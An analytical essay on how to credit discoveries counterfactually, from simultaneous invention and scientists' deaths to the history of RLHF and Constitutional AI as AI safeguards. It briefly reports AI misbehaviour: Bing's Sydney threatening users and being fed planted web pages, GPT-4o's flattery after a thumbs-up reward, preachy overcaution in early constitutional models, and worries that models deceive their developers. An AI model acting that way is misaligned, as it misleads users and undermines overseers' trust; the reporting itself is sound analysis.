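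Structural biologists overestimate the competition they face. The 822 who answered a survey by Hill and Stein put the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when the real figure was 3 per cent. They also thought the loser would get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner, but the real difference was 21 per cent. Researchers' own estimates of how easily others could replace them may therefore be unreliable.

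New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of such studies, concludes that ties affect 2 to 3 per cent of academic papers at most, and about 0.02 per cent of US patent applications. It then treats the rate for papers as the yearly chance that someone else publishes an idea a researcher has dropped. On that assumption, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent.

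That would make most speedups enormous, but it treats all ideas as equally attractive. Suppose instead that 50 ideas out of 1,000 are promising and each have a 50 per cent chance a year of occurring to someone else, while the other 950 each have a 0.2 per cent chance. The overall rate is still about 2.7 per cent. Rivals would reach nearly all of the promising ideas within a few years, but after 20 years more than 900 of the others would still not have occurred to anyone else. Of the 27 ties expected in the first year, 25 would involve promising ideas. A historian who collected only ties would see almost none of the other 950 ideas and might well conclude that discoveries are inevitable.

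Protein research does seem to be uneven in this way. Hill and Stein (2025) predict in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, and their data support this. Teams also finish contested structures faster, but less well. A rival can therefore change the form of a result as well as its date. Teams that had not yet deposited anything when a rival beat them also tended to add more structures to their papers and write more about what the protein does.

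Chance alone can produce many simultaneous discoveries, even when many other discoveries go unmade. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. About 264 apples would be grabbed by more than one man, and 368 would stay on the tree.

Some of the inventions counted as simultaneous were also not the same invention. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that the 1922 list treated the electric telegraph as one invention, although Henry, Morse, Steinheil, and Cooke and Wheatstone had built different telegraphs.

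### When a leading scientist dies

Economists have used the deaths of scientists to study what happens when, unlike in a tie, there may be nobody else already doing the work.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that compares the wording and subject headings of papers to find the small subfields in which each scientist had recently worked. They then compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist had not died.

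Relative to the comparison group, papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Five years after the death, the rise had fully offset the fall, so judging by the number of papers, the death would seem to have made hardly any difference.

Most of the growth, though, came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but drew on more recent ideas, and all of the growth was in papers that cited nothing from within the subfield. Many of these papers were influential, and the number in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by 38 per cent.

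The stars rarely kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge grant applications at the main US funder, and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Even after a star's death, fewer outsiders entered the subfield if its researchers were a close group of co-authors or if the star's collaborators influenced funding, although most of these differences are too uncertain to rely on.

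So the study found that research changed direction but its rate changed little. The newcomers did not publish more in total, because they were leaving other subjects to work on this one, and nobody knows what those subjects lost. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against concluding that the stars had done harm overall. Half of them were 61 or older when they died, and the subfields had already benefited from their best work. Still, a group that does good research can take up a role that others would have filled differently, and perhaps better. Its enablement credit for those years could then be negative.

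### Dismissal, exile and isolation

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), the economist Fabian Waldinger found that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts did not become less productive when they lost colleagues, even outstanding ones. The departments as a whole did suffer. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with wartime bombing. Losing a tenth of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades. The same loss of buildings cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

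Both studies measure scientists' publications and citations, so they can show whether the pace of research changed but not whether its direction did. They also measure the loss to Germany, which was larger than the loss to the world because many of the dismissed scholars continued their work abroad.

Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger studied the chemists among them in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014). They compared US patents in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new people entered them rather than because existing inventors produced more. The émigrés changed the rate of patenting within their fields and also the direction of American chemistry as a whole, by drawing people towards the subjects they knew.

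Outsiders entered a field both when a leading biologist died and when a leading émigré chemist arrived. This is probably because the émigrés brought knowledge that few people in the United States had, whereas the biologists dominated subfields that were already well established.

War has also cut whole research communities off from each other. New Things Under the Sun describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike every year until the war ended. If discoveries were inevitable in the short run, the two sides should have kept finding the same things.

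Soviet mathematicians were isolated for much longer. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold opened up areas in which American mathematicians did far less work than their numbers would suggest. Around 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. This is good evidence that isolation changes the direction of research, but weaker evidence about its effect on the rate of progress. When Soviet ideas reached the United States, the number of mathematics papers and the citations to them changed little.

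### Biology without Darwin

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection, in one of the best-known cases of independent discovery, and an essay from Wallace in 1858 pushed Darwin to publish. That makes Darwin's speedup seem tiny. The historian Peter Bowler disagrees in *Darwin Deleted* (2013), a counterfactual history in which the young Darwin drowns during the voyage of the *Beagle*.

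In Bowler's alternative history, biologists still come to accept evolution in the later nineteenth century, because fossils and embryos already pointed to it and writers such as Herbert Spencer were arguing for it. But they explain it without natural selection. Some believe that animals pass on characteristics they acquired during their lives, and others that something inside the organism drives its evolution along a fixed path. Wallace has the idea of natural selection but makes little impression, because he is not well known, lacks the mass of evidence Darwin built up over twenty years, and does not use Darwin's comparison with breeders, who choose which animals will mate. Natural selection becomes important only in the twentieth century, with the new science of heredity.

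By then, the study of how embryos develop is still central to evolutionary biology in Bowler's version, and biologists are less inclined to see genes as a blueprint that determines everything about an organism. In the real world, Darwin's interest in small inherited differences helped put heredity at the centre of the subject, and embryology was marginal for much of the twentieth century.

Darwin's credit therefore depends on the achievement. He gets credit for a modest speedup in the acceptance of evolution and a speedup of around half a century for natural selection. He gets enablement credit for the central place of heredity, and that credit could be positive or negative.

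The best support for Bowler is how slowly biologists accepted natural selection. Around 1900, forty years after Darwin's book appeared, many accepted evolution but doubted that natural selection was its main cause. General agreement came only in the 1930s and 1940s. If Darwin could not persuade them sooner, Wallace alone would probably have done no better. However, the delay also reduces Darwin's credit, because a theory has little effect while most of a profession sets it aside. Bowler also has to guess how Wallace would have behaved without Darwin to defer to. Wallace might have spent the next twenty years collecting the missing evidence himself.

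### Could science have reached other results?

In Bowler's account, biologists eventually find natural selection. Philosophers disagree about whether every successful science would have to reach our results. *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility* (Kidd, 2015) starts from the philosopher Ian Hacking's definition, under which a correct result is inevitable if any other well-resourced and rigorous investigation of the same subject would have contained or implied it. Anyone who calls a result contingent faces an objection Hacking named "put up or shut up", meaning they should produce the alternative. For instance, the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller suggested that biologists need not have come to think of genes as the organism's master controller, and a critic can ask to see the biology they would have had instead.

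Kidd replies that nobody could meet this demand. A complete alternative to molecular biology would take as many people and years as the real one did, so the lack of one doesn't show that one was impossible. But people who believe in inevitability cannot prove their case either, because they would have to know what every other line of research would have found. They may say instead that a result was inevitable given the questions, methods and institutions of the time. In Kidd's view this concedes the argument, since all of those could have been different.

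Kidd concludes that everyone should accept some contingency, and that the question is how much. This is convincing about science in general, but it does not show that any particular result was contingent, and a claim to enablement credit is always about a particular result.

With safeguards, the alternative is much easier to build. Someone who believes that companies would have used a blacklist instead of training models to refuse can write a blacklist and try it on the same requests. The test can show how much worse off users would have been with the blacklist, but not that companies would have chosen it.

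### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

Since ties are a poor guide to most of science, one could look instead for discoveries with no apparent rival. A common candidate is Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, published in 1948. The nearest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and others in the 1920s, lacked the central theorems, and nobody seems to have come much closer in the twenty years between.

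After Shannon published his theory in 1948, anyone halfway to the same result had no reason to finish and may have left no trace, so it is hard to tell how close others were. The twenty quiet years before 1948 are weak evidence too, since the field might have become ready for the theory only shortly before Shannon produced it.

Other discoveries seem less dependent on the people who made them. In 1964 two researchers at Bell Labs accidentally detected the faint radiation left over from the early universe with a sensitive radio antenna. A group at Princeton was already preparing to look for it.

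A long lead is easiest to prove when other researchers ignored the discovery. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and other botanists didn't arrive at them until 1900. He was 34 years ahead but earns almost no speedup credit, because hardly anyone used his work before 1900.

Secrecy can provide better evidence. In the 1670s Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw microbes through lenses he made by a secret method. Other people learned what he had seen but had to work out how to make such lenses themselves, and they took decades to match him. His is one of the few cases in which a discovery had an immediate effect and we can still tell how far behind everyone else was.

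### What carries over to AI safeguards

AI companies compete for the same customers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they are likely to develop a safeguard at about the same time when it also helps sell the product. For example, they developed methods for training models on written rules almost simultaneously.

*Timing Technology*, an essay on why correct forecasts seldom make anyone rich, argues that multiple invention is the rule in technology. People foresaw smartphones and virtual reality long before either worked well, and success went to whoever happened to try once the last obstacle was gone. If safeguards follow this pattern, proposing one years in advance earns little credit, because it will arrive when models are good enough to make it work. But the essay also quotes Oculus founder Palmer Luckey as saying that someone could have built his virtual-reality headset in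 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention. A research community can pay attention before there is a market.

Rapid growth should shorten the wait for a replacement. Suppose the chance that somebody else has an idea starts at 2.5 per cent a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance that someone has had the idea reaches 50 per cent after about 27 years. If the rate doubles every two years as the field grows, this takes about seven years. This assumes newcomers spread across all the open problems. If they crowd into the most promising ones, as the protein researchers did, finding a replacement for work on a neglected problem may take as long as before.

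The deaths of star biologists are a weaker guide to AI. They worked in mature subfields, and many outsiders had the training and grants to move in. A young field may have few such outsiders, so a better comparison for its early years is probably the émigré chemists, whose presence brought other researchers into their subjects.

None of these losses took away the reason for doing the work. When a cancer biologist died, thousands of other people still wanted to understand cancer. Losing the alignment community could take away the motive along with the researchers, at least for safeguards that no customer asks for.

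Finally, papers, citations and patents measure what researchers produce, but credit for a safeguard depends on what companies put into use, and much of that work is secret. A company may be weeks from releasing the same filter as its rival and then drop the project without telling anyone, which makes ties look rarer than they are. AI has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, so anyone who wants to know how close the runner-up was must rely on publication dates and insiders' recollections. Insiders can be unreliable, as with the structural biologists, whose estimate of their chance of losing a race was nine times too high.

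## Training models from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI used it to help turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, and the alignment community has argued ever since about whether its members did more good or harm by developing RLHF.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard example is InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They started from GPT-3, a model that could only continue text. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then fine-tuned the model to imitate those answers. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and a company can end training after it.

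RLHF then collects comparisons. The model writes several answers to the same request (between four and nine for InstructGPT), and a contractor ranks them. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one consistently, and they can often recognise a good answer they could not have written.

The company uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a request and an answer and returns a score, r. The scores have to predict which answer people will choose:

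P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by one point and to 95 per cent if A leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. The model can then score any number of answers that nobody has read.

In the last stage the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm tries to increase

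r − β log(p / p₀)

where p is the probability the model now gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is the strength of a penalty for changing. If β is 0.2, an answer that scores 3 and has become 100 times as likely counts for 3 − 0.2 × 4.6, or about 2.1. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A language model that moves too far from its starting point finds answers that score well and that people dislike.

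Contractors can rank answers lower for being false, abusive or dangerous, which makes RLHF a safeguard, and higher for being useful, which makes a better product. A single ranking often reflects both judgments, so it is hard to separate the method's safety benefit from its capability spillover.

### Two lines of descent

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula for preferences in 1952, long before language models existed. In 2008 Brad Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, let a person train a Tetris-playing program by signalling approval or disapproval as it played. A few years later Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag in France showed people pairs of behaviours, asked which was better, and learned a scoring function from the answers. Both academic groups wanted to spare programmers from having to write out a goal. They worked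 on small problems, and often had to choose by hand which features of the behaviour the scoring function could use.

Christiano's worries about very capable AI led him to the idea, which he first wrote about in 2015. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at an essay he published in 2016, which argued that people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, so researchers could already work on aligning it. In the longer term, Christiano hoped to use methods in which AI helps with the judging, such as iterated amplification. All such methods learn from expensive human judgements, and most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that was impractical. He wanted to show that the simplest version worked.

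He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered using simulated feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use feedback from real people. In the resulting paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. They used the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, but with deep neural networks in place of hand-chosen features.

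Training language models with human feedback took longer. A prototype in mid-2017 was not promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and built a larger team, which in 2019 finished its first project that trained a language model on human preferences. Christiano says his schedule had been about two and a half times too optimistic. A follow-up on summarising text looked ready for use in products, and Ryan Lowe led the work that became InstructGPT.

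ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, according to *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI. John Schulman, who led the work on WebGPT, argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers motivated by alignment joined him. Someone on the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web.

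Academic papers had described the main ideas for training models on human preferences by 2012, so it is very likely that someone would eventually have done it. But academics did not have the large language models, the contractors or the software, so their work is weak evidence of *when* a company would have combined these with the ideas.

### A few days or sixteen weeks

In early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defence of his work. He wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His team had done it before it mattered much commercially, and companies would have done it once it did. But he argued that doing it early let people start sooner on the problems that RLHF doesn't solve. It also pushed companies towards a clean and flexible method, in which developers can change what they reward, rather than a collection of improvised fixes.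 He was mainly claiming speedup credit, with some enablement credit for the method's form.

He thought the head start was valuable for several reasons. It is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw of RLHF before anyone has built it. Researchers learn more about such flaws by studying a working system than by arguing. Debate and similar proposals also use the same technical parts as RLHF, and somebody has to learn how to make them work.

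Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck and was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that if RLHF had been bound to happen, other companies would have done it between the two releases. He put that gap at a year and a half, though it was nearly two and a half years. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He also remembered being told earlier both that RLHF probably wouldn't happen without safety researchers and that it would make little commercial difference. Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF wouldn't happen. He expected Schulman's team would have built ChatGPT with RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't accept this as independent evidence, because Schulman cared about safety too.

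Each of them guessed how much sooner powerful AI would arrive, but the guesses refer to different causes.

| Estimate | Whose | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 |
| 1 to 2 weeks | Christiano | A rise of 2 to 5 per cent in total AI investment |
| 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT |
| 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka | The investment and competition that followed ChatGPT |

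Habryka first said that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable, because if every important event of those years were credited with a similar sum, the total would far exceed the amount by which investment could have varied. He later noticed that this objection was too strong. If the uncertainty in total investment is $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each contribute an uncertainty of $10 billion, because the squares of independent uncertainties add up (100 × 10² = 100²).

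The sum also mattered less than it had seemed. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano readily accepted that. They still disagreed about the money's effect. Habryka thought it would go to AGI much more directly than most AI investment, and gave it three to five times the weight. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also included a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse, which accounts for the rest.

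The disagreement about RLHF itself is larger. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot fine-tuned on good conversations would have had much the same effect, so hardly any of the one to four weeks he attributed to ChatGPT was due to RLHF. In his view, ChatGPT drew so much attention because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and now anyone could talk to one for free. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out.

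### What companies would have used instead

Several substitutes for RLHF existed at the time, including supervised fine-tuning on answers that human reviewers had rated highly. OpenAI sold a model trained this way, text-davinci-002, and a closely related one trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. The two may also have differed in their pretraining data, so RLHF might not account for all of that advantage.

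Users' impressions varied. One commenter had been unimpressed by several conversations with text-davinci-002, then tried ChatGPT on the day of its release and thought it was clearly better. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected, more importantly, that average scores on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of what happens when thousands of hostile users try to make a model misbehave. Another commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that fear of bad answers keeps companies from releasing products. If so, RLHF made deployment earlier as well as safer.

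Google's LaMDA is a useful comparison because it came from outside the alignment community. Google fine-tuned it on conversations that paid workers had rated. The system generated several possible replies, discarded those that looked unsafe, and chose the best of the rest. So by early 2022 a second large company had a fluent chatbot without RLHF, though LaMDA also relied on human ratings. Google kept LaMDA largely away from the public, and nobody knows how it would have performed with ChatGPT's users.

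Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, to the public in February 2023, and it was soon threatening some of its users. Habryka took this as a natural experiment in which Microsoft had apparently used the next best method after RLHF and the result was not a product it could sell. But the belief that Microsoft had skipped RLHF rested on guesses by Gwern. Christiano found the guesses plausible but concluded that Microsoft had done supervised fine-tuning badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, unlike text-davinci-002 and LaMDA. It could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Ngo still cites Sydney as a chatbot trained without RLHF, but adds no evidence about how Microsoft trained it.

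Ngo also cites InstructGPT's finding that people preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one with 175 billion. He describes the larger model as GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, and the chart he refers to does use a supervised model of that size as the baseline for scoring the others. But the result Ouyang and colleagues announced was a win over GPT-3 without any fine-tuning, so the hundredfold difference in size reflects everything OpenAI did after pretraining, including the supervised stage. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, suggested that the small model had also adapted to the tastes of the particular people who judged it. Ngo first thought this changed little, but conceded under questioning that it could reduce the figure considerably.

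The InstructGPT paper also tests a substitute that takes much less work, which is to give GPT-3 a prompt containing a few examples of good answers. People preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the prompt in 71 per cent. The prompt therefore raised GPT-3's win rate against InstructGPT from 15 per cent to 29 per cent.

The earlier OpenAI paper on summarising, by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, is better evidence for Habryka's view. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model about ten times as large. Reinforcement learning added a good deal, though on a single narrow task.

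Given these substitutes, companies without RLHF would probably have fine-tuned chatbots on highly rated answers and added filters. These chatbots would probably have been nearly as fluent but easier to provoke into bad answers. Companies might have delayed their release for some months, as Google did with LaMDA, and people worried about the pace of AI would have seen that delay as a benefit.

### Who the someone else was

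*What just happened?* (August 2026) focuses more on whether anyone in Christiano's position could make a fair estimate than on whether his is right. Ngo argues that people can imagine so many alternative pasts and futures that they can nearly always find one in which their work did good. Salaries, prestige and the wish to matter then influence which one they choose.

His best evidence is that three companies built similar systems within about a year, and that people motivated by alignment were prominent at each. OpenAI built InstructGPT, and DeepMind built Sparrow, a chatbot whose development Irving led after moving there from OpenAI. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, trained its own helpful and harmless assistant with RLHF. Researchers could excuse their work on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway, even though that person was often a former colleague who could make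 the same excuse.

This near-tie is weak evidence that RLHF was bound to arrive within months, because the teams were not independent. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has said he expected Sparrow to fail because reinforcement learning alone seemed too easy, and that the team went ahead anyway. Irving might have done much the same work without Christiano, but if everyone who came to language models out of concern about AGI had been absent, it is unclear who at DeepMind would have pushed for it.

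Christiano's figure of a few days and Habryka's of eight to sixteen weeks could both be right, because they measure different things. Christiano's is for a single researcher whose colleagues remain, while Habryka's is for a product that drew on the work of many people. A funder judging the alignment community as a whole needs something closer to Habryka's figure, reduced by whatever Google and others would have done without that community.

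Christiano thinks the strongest case that safety-minded people did harm concerns their help in training large language models in the first place, rather than RLHF. Ngo's account of the history supports this. Amodei pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, arguing partly that better models would help alignment research. As far as Ngo knows, Christiano opposed that strategy inside OpenAI.

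Several people who replied to Ngo thought he was avoiding the hard part. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge), said he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself. He would change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wanted the benefits counted as well as the harms. Ngo replied that this would require evaluating the kind of counterfactual he thinks nobody can evaluate reliably. He proposes instead that the community treat appeals to such counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity, for instance by criticising an employer.

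That rule would protect people from some convenient arguments, but it cannot settle what RLHF did. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to trust an estimate less, but it does not show how far off the estimate is or, if the person has mixed motives, even in which direction. Ngo's suspicion also fits some careers better than others. One reader pointed out that Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and went on to a small organisation doing theoretical alignment research, which is not what one would expect of someone motivated by money and prestige.

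Ngo also changed his mind a little after another reader told him that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of most alignment research, had praised the 2020 summarising paper. Yudkowsky liked it because the team had foreseen that optimising too hard against a reward model would make the summaries worse, and had measured when this happened. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

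### Overhangs

Christiano also argued that even if RLHF did speed up AI, slowing it down would have gained little. Without RLHF, he argued, the public would have underestimated language models for longer. This would have created an overhang, a stock of unused potential, such as computer chips or known techniques, that people can suddenly draw on. Progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later. He would rather that training the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because the lower sum leaves more room for a sudden increase in spending.

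To illustrate the overhang argument, suppose a safeguard needs three years of work that cannot start until models are good enough to study. Such models arrive in year 10 and dangerous ones in year 12, so the safeguard is ready in year 13, a year late. Now suppose early investment brings the models worth studying forward to year 9 but the dangerous ones only to year 11.5, because some of the easy progress has already happened. The safeguard is then ready in year 12, half a year late. The need date moved by half a year and the safeguard by a whole year, so k in the gap formula is 2. Demand from customers alone would keep k between 0 and 1, but according to the overhang argument it can be higher.

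Ngo complains that people have used this reasoning to excuse speeding up almost anything. People who want to accelerate algorithms assume that chips will be the limit later, while those who want more investment assume that the limit will be something else. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". He says that work done earlier normally lets people do more later. If early investment brought the dangerous models forward to year 10.5 instead, the safeguard would be a year and a half late and k would be about 0.67.

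Hardware was the most plausible limit, but it has turned out to depend on AI's success. Ngo cites a figure attributing 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI investment. He also recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster progress would reduce the overhang of computing power, but later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories that would increase it.

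One reader defended a narrower form of the argument, saying it had always been about how quickly AI improves once it is close to dangerous, not when dangerous AI arrives. If AI systems come to automate AI research, they will improve more slowly with fewer chips to run on, and an earlier start means fewer chips. This is a fair point that Ngo's objection about the date doesn't answer. But the reader admitted that impressive products can attract more spending on hardware, which would undermine the argument. Another participant thought AI would probably begin to automate research just as that spending was growing fastest, making the attempt to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible. If RLHF helped to start the spending, as Habryka believes, it is a poor example of work that reduces an overhang.

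### What came after RLHF

Christiano's main claim was that early RLHF would lead to better methods sooner. He has since raised the strongest objection himself, which is that most of the follow-up work did not go well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on fairly small models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on something that succeeded at a smaller scale. Ngo goes further and says that the next method more or less never came.

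Marks argued that RLHF had to come before debate because a team that trained a model through debate would need a plain RLHF model for comparison. Without one, they could not tell whether any improvement came from the debate or only from the human judgements that came with it. This supports doing RLHF first, but not doing it several years before debate was possible.

Human comparisons are now one of several signals used in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, by rewarding mathematics and programming answers that passed automatic checks, and used reward models based on preferences for more general requests. AI systems also now do much of the judging that contractors used to do. Ngo thinks Anthropic relies on these systems so heavily that it can no longer keep track of whether its models deceive it.

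Pretraining has reduced how much models need to learn from feedback. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who believes models now come out of pretraining with a fairly good understanding of human values. The comparisons then mainly influence which parts of that understanding a model acts on.

Human ratings can still strongly affect a model's behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Companies rarely publish how much of each kind of feedback they use, so outsiders can't tell what share of current training relies on human comparisons.

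Companies still generate answers, score them and reinforce the good ones, though in some cases a program or another model does the scoring instead of human contractors. The survival of this general design is some evidence for Christiano's claim that he influenced the method's form. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason through long problems. If the people and software behind RLHF made that possible sooner, Habryka's figure may be too low, because neither he nor Christiano could have counted this spillover in early 2023.

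### Which disagreement changes the sign

In the gap formula, the chance of failure falls by about f(0) × [d − (1 − k)e]. Here the safeguard is some later method for overseeing models too capable for people to judge unaided, and d is how much sooner that method will be ready because researchers developed RLHF early. Christiano and Habryka were estimating e, the spillover, and neither put a number on d.

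The table uses a density of 0.1 per year, as for the monitor, and sets k to zero. Its columns are a few days (taken as three), four weeks and sixteen weeks. Four weeks is both Christiano's upper figure for the release of ChatGPT and the low end of RLHF's share on Habryka's account.

| Later method ready sooner by (d) | AI sooner by 3 days | AI sooner by 4 weeks | AI sooner by 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
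| Nothing | 0.1 points worse | 0.8 points worse | 3.1 points worse |
| 8 weeks | 1.5 points better | 0.8 points better | 1.5 points worse |
| Half a year | 4.9 points better | 4.2 points better | 1.9 points better |

The size of the spillover determines whether RLHF did good or harm overall only if the later method gained more than a few days and less than about four months. If it gained half a year, RLHF did good even on Habryka's highest figure for the spillover, while with no gain RLHF did harm even on Christiano's lowest, though very little. Ngo's remark that the next method never came is therefore a stronger objection to Christiano's case than Habryka's $10 billion figure.

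Whether RLHF was bound to happen has less bearing on whether the work deserves credit or blame than the amount of debate suggests. One of Christiano's critics argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work was neutral, and if they wouldn't have, it was harmful because it advanced AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it is inevitable, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The length of the head start on RLHF affects how much credit or blame the work deserves, but not which. Suppose each year of head start made the later method ready 0.2 years sooner and made powerful AI arrive 0.05 years sooner. A one-year head start then lowers the chance of failure by 1.5 points, and a three-year head start lowers it by 4.5. If the two effects were swapped, the three-year head start would do three times as much harm as the one-year head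 start.

Demand could still make up for a small d. Ngo expects that companies will soon want scalable oversight for commercial reasons, to train models on tasks with no automatic check. For such methods, k is close to 1, so spillover does little damage. However, he also expects most of this work to be good enough to produce training data for current models but not to supervise much more capable ones. Customers may not ask in time for methods that could supervise those models. In that case, k stays low, and the benefit of early RLHF depends on research that had made slow progress by the time Christiano assessed it.

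## Written principles for model behaviour

RLHF spreads a company's intentions across tens of thousands of rankings, too many for anyone to read through and summarise. A company can instead write down how its model should behave and train the model to follow that document. Companies would probably have written rules of some kind without the alignment community, so the community could earn enablement credit only for what the documents contain.

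### How a model learns from a document

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) described Anthropic's first version of the method. Bai and colleagues started with a model they had trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks it for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. The researchers then picked one of 16 written principles at random and asked the model to criticise its own answer, for instance by finding anything harmful, unethical or illegal in it. Finally, they had the model rewrite the answer. In the wifi example, the new version calls the break-in an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting on each of about 183,000 requests and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

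In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each request and another model picks the less harmful one, again using a principle drawn at random. These judgements replace human rankings of harm. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on them together with human rankings of helpfulness, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF. Human guidance on what counts as harm therefore consisted of about a page of principles and a few worked examples.

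Paid testers found the resulting model less harmful than RLHF models that were about as helpful, and it almost never gave stock refusals. With too much training, it became preachy and assured people who had asked offensive questions that they were valued and cared for. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With RLHF, the same correction could have required collecting new rankings.

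The first Constitutional AI models learned preferences that followed from written principles, but did not have to learn the principles themselves. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety policies. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy and reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the requests and fine-tunes on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. During reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores the answers.

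*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic now also teaches the model the text of its constitution. AI systems write many documents about the constitution and stories about fictional AIs that live up to it, and the model trains on these much as it does in pretraining. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on conversations that apply the constitution to hard questions, and afterwards uses reinforcement learning in a wide range of settings.

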